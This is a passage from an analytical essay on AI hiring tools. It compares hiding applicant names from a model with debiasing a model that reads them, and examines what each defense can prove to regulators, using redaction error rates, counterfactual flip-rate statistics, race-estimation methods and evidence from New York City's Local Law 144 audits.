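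The best argument on the other side is that the finished model applies one rule to everyone. If it never receives race or a proxy for it, two applicants with the same qualifications get the same score. The labels can help engineers find and remove an existing dependence on race. Under *Ricci*, employers may consider, before administering a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Under Title VII's third step, employers are also expected to adopt less discriminatory alternatives, which they can hardly identify without comparing results by group.

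The CFPB's opponents add that the agency gave no examples of lenders that had considered protected characteristics to avoid liability. They also argue that approving one borrower does not require refusing another. The second argument is weaker in hiring, where two applicants often compete for one job.

Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different methods. Equal-rate training is hardest to defend when the model can see names, because the model may learn a separate standard for each group. Isolating the scorer from names prevents this, but the training may still reduce how much experience counts because of experience's racial effect. Training on matched pairs is the easiest to defend, because it uses no real applicant's race and is designed to favor neither group.

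Black and colleagues think it is safer to use labels only to compare finished models than to use them in training. The investigators at Upstart took this approach and set aside methods that used protected attributes to change the model. This approach may still not satisfy the strictest critics. The CFPB quotes Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, in which he objects to making employers evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies and then base decisions on those outcomes. Someone who picks the model with the smaller racial gap has arguably done that.

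## What can each defense prove to a regulator?

Architectural isolation lets an employer prove, for each applicant, what the decision component received. With in-model debiasing, the employer can only estimate, from a sample of test files, how often a proxy changes the decision. Neither defense shows that groups have fair outcomes. Testing for fair outcomes requires data on applicants' race and sex, which a blinded system withholds from the decision component.

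### Three claims an employer might make

A regulator might ask the hospital whether its screening system discriminated against Keisha Booker. The hospital might respond that the decision component never received the proxy (an input claim), that the decision does not change when only the proxy changes (an invariance claim), or that selection rates do not differ between groups without justification (an outcome claim).

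| Claim | Isolated system | Debiased model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Can prove it for each file | Can't make it, because the model reads the proxy | Stored inputs, redaction checks, recoverability tests |
| Invariance | Follows for the proxies it removed, apart from randomness | Can support it with an estimate | Paired audits |
| Outcome | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test | Selection rates by group, and proof that the criteria matter to the job |

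The hospital's postal-code rule never uses names, so the input and invariance claims are both true for names. But the rule still advances 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the outcome claim needs its own evidence.

### Proving what the decision component received

The hospital can start with a data-flow record, which lists each component, what it receives and which databases it can open. This record describes the design, but to show what happened to Booker's application, the hospital also needs the stored inputs. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind automated claims, points out that without such records for each candidate, an auditor has to reconstruct the scoring from logs.

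The hospital should store every component's input, because the scorer's input alone would not show whether the extractor had read Booker's name. It should also give an outside party a copy of the log, or a code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log. Otherwise a regulator has to trust that nobody changed it.

Searching each stored input for the applicant's name, address and email misses nicknames, misspellings and proxies that nobody listed, so someone also has to read a sample of files.

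That sample gives a redaction error rate, which is easy to misread. Suppose a masking program catches 99% of names and a typical file contains 12. If the misses are independent, the share of files with at least one visible name is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

In practice, a program that doesn't recognize an unusual surname may miss it every time. The misses are then concentrated in fewer files, each of which shows the name repeatedly. The hospital should therefore report the share of files with a leak as well as the share of details missed. It should also break the file leak rate down by group, since Mansfield and colleagues found that masking systems miss some groups' names more often than others'. An overall leak rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for most applicants and 5% for a group that makes up a ninth of the pool.

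In Booker's own case, her file matters more than the average. The hospital can show her lawyer the exact form the scorer received, and anyone can see whether her name is on it. An auditor can also rerun her application under another name and compare the two forms without access to the scorer.

None of this covers the proxies left in the text. A form without Booker's name might still include "Spelman College". For these, the hospital can run a recoverability test on the text the scorer received and report the result with the chance accuracy and the classifier it used.

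### Why proof of invariance is statistical

A debiased model reads Booker's name, and nobody can yet certify from its parameters that the name has no effect. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, since it rarely mentions race even when race changed the decision. Rerunning her application under other names tests only that application, so the hospital has to generalize from a sample of applications to say anything about future applicants.

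Suppose it tests 3,000 pairs of files and no decision changes. The true flip rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in 3,000 independent pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. If 50,000 people apply in a year, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to about 50 decisions that depend on the name.

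Finding no flips would also be unusual, since the lowest flip rate among the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested was 2.3%. If the hospital found five flips in 3,000 pairs, the upper limit on the flip rate would rise to about 0.35%, and the hospital would have to rerun identical files to find out how many of the flips were noise.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the hospital made its 3,000 pairs by putting 100 pairs of names on each of 30 résumés, and the name matters only for certain kinds of résumé, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent pairs would. The limit is then about 10%.

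The test files also have to resemble real applications, including borderline ones, and include enough pairs for rare cases. If only 150 of the 3,000 files contain African American English, finding no flips suggests only that the flip rate for those files is below about 2%. The prompt has to match the one the hospital uses. This limit covers only the proxies that the pairs vary.

### What an update does to the evidence

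The measured limit applies only to the model version that the hospital tested, not to later updates, even those the provider describes as minor. As Tripathy and Buckmann showed, retraining a tiny part of a model can be enough to make it biased.

A quick retest can catch a large change but not a small one:

| Pairs retested | Chance of seeing a flip if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Upper limit if none flip |
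|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.1% |

The hospital has to run all 3,000 pairs again to restore its original limit. It also has to know that the model changed, and an employer that rents its model may find out only if the provider announces the change.

Isolation is easier to maintain because updating the scorer doesn't change what it receives, so the claim about its inputs still holds. Updating the masker or the extractor can change those inputs, and the hospital would then have to repeat its redaction checks. Even an isolated system needs a new outcome test after the scorer changes, because the new version may weigh experience or education differently.

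### An applicant-tracking audit from August 2026

Automation can make frequent retesting affordable. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed mainly by staff at the Indian arm of ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. The paper demonstrates the method on invented candidates, not on a deployed system.

For each of five jobs, language models wrote 100 résumés. Only some matched the job, so that the audit could also detect a system that promotes unqualified members of a favored group. The models then wrote nine altered versions of each résumé, suggesting different combinations of sex and origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. Another model extracted the role, skills, education and similar facts into a form. A ranking model scored how closely the form matched the job description, and the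 ten highest-scoring résumés out of 100 made the shortlist.

The researchers applied nine measures to the neutral résumés and the nine altered versions, for a total of 90 checks. Of these, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. The flip rate, based on 500 pairs for each version, ranged from 1.6% to 3.2%, below their limit of 5%.

These flip rates look small partly because 90 of every 100 candidates were not on the shortlist to begin with. A rate of 3.2% means 16 decisions changed, with eight candidates losing a place and eight gaining one. The five jobs had only 50 places in total, so 16% of the shortlist changed. The 5% limit would have allowed almost a quarter of it to change.

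A bigger problem is that the audit ranked each altered version only against the same version of other résumés. If the system subtracted the same amount from the score of every résumé that mentions a disability, their order would stay the same and the flip rate would be zero, even though those candidates would fall behind in a mixed pool. The audit's "impact ratios" of 0.84 to 0.92 measure how much of the original shortlist remained, not how groups' selection rates compare, because ranking each version separately gave every version exactly ten places per job. The audit's comparison of average scores could reveal a uniform penalty, but it found only tiny differences, of 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favor of the altered versions.

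Yashwant and colleagues ran the audit once, so we can't tell how many of the flips came from randomness in writing the résumés or extracting the facts. They say repeated trials are necessary before anyone relies on the results for legal purposes. The altered versions also changed several details at once. The version with the largest effect described an older, disabled woman, and we can't tell from the audit which of those details mattered.

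The summary grade conceals more than it tells a regulator. Seven of the 90 checks compare the neutral résumés with themselves and cannot fail. The grade counts a failure as three times as serious as a call for investigation:

risk score = (3 × failures + investigations) / (3 × checks)

A score below 15% is labeled "low risk". The demonstration scored 1.5%, but a system that failed the flip-rate check for all nine altered versions and passed everything else would score 27 / 270 = 10% and get the same label. A regulator should ask for the counts behind such a label.

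### Invariance does not settle outcomes

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) shows how large a gap can remain after removing the direct effect of protected attributes. Barach trained a simple model on a public census dataset, using high income as a stand-in for being advanced by an employer. Resetting each person's sex, race and age indicators to a privileged baseline and scoring them again changed 8% of decisions.

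Barach next replaced each of those decisions with the one the model gave after the reset. Women's selection rate rose from 0.08 to 0.45 times men's, and non-white people's rose from 0.39 to 0.58 times white people's. Both ratios stayed well below four fifths because education and working hours, which the audit treated as merit, also differed between groups.

The correction would also have done little for the people it was meant to help. It would have changed only 0.9% of all decisions from rejection to acceptance, while changing 7.1% from acceptance to rejection. By these figures, the share of people advanced would have fallen from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer instead of correcting them automatically.

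An outcome test applied only at the end of the process can miss earlier disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity. But the gender ratio in shortlisting was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for mid-salary jobs, both below the four-fifths benchmark. The hospital should compare groups at each stage, from extraction to interview.

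### How a blinded employer can obtain group data

The hospital can ask applicants for their race and sex on a separate, voluntary form and store the answers under their applicant numbers, without giving the scorer access to them. Only an audit team would have permission to link the answers to decisions. Alternatively, the hospital could send both sets of records to an outside auditor, who would return only the totals.

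*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) found that US law required mortgage lenders to collect data on applicants' protected traits, such as race and sex, but barred other consumer lenders from doing so, with narrow exceptions such as testing their own decisions. The Federal Reserve twice considered relaxing the ban but kept it, partly from fear that collecting the data would make discrimination easier. Supporters of collection replied that this had not happened in mortgage lending.

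Where nobody has asked applicants, an auditor can estimate race from surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the auditor divides each product by the sum of the products to get probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people named Booker are Black and 40% are white, and that Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in Booker's district. The products are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the probability that she is Black is 2.4 / 2.8, or 86%. If she moved to a suburb where the district ratio was reversed, the estimate would drop to 27%.

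In 2013, US agencies found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Ally had no record of its customers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method to decide who should share in an $80 million settlement. Bogen and colleagues report that some white borrowers received checks by mistake.

Estimates can still be useful for comparing groups, but errors can hide a disparity. In the hospital's pool, the true selection rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, a ratio of 0.67. Suppose the estimates put a quarter of each group in the other one, at random. The measured rates become

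A: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

B: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%

The ratio is now 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Errors in the race estimates can also exaggerate a gap. If the hospital selects by postal code and the auditor estimates race partly from postal code, the people labeled group B will disproportionately be those the hospital rejected. An auditor should therefore check the estimates against a sample of applicants who have stated their race.

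Some applicants may not state their group on a voluntary form. Suppose 20 more people apply without stating theirs, and all of them belong to group B. Group B's selection rate would be 40 / 120 = 33% if the hospital rejected them all and 60 / 120 = 50% if it advanced them all. Group A's rate is 60%, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.83. The hospital can narrow this range by checking how many of the 20 it advanced.

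### How New York's mandated audits have worked

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make employers publish outcome evidence. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

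Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find and located 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The researchers knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

Missing data make the better results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move, using the same worst-case reasoning as in the hospital example. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, which is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

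Some audits did not measure the employer's own decisions. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. The law also allows test data when real data are too scarce, and about 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit showed nothing about how the tool treats people.

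Audits also often left out the tool's version number, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, readers couldn't tell whether the software, the applicants or the method had changed. The law requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023 had a counterpart for 2024.

For tools that give scores, the law's measure can miss disparities among the applicants who get interviews. It compares the share of each group scoring above the median, but employers usually interview far fewer than half their applicants. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 50 from each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. If the 20 highest scorers are 15 people from group A and five from group B, the ratio for a shortlist of 20 is 0.33. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's metrics, found that the measure could also underestimate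 bias in a real recruitment case.

The rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An auditor could therefore comply without examining any stored inputs or running a paired test.

Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of enforcement. The city agency had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes, including asking for demonstrations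 of hiring tools where appropriate.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects tougher enforcement, because the agency now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. That may lead more employers to publish audits. But unless the city also changes what an audit must contain, employers that hide names from their model and employers that tell it to ignore them will publish the same kind of table, which won't show whether either defense works.
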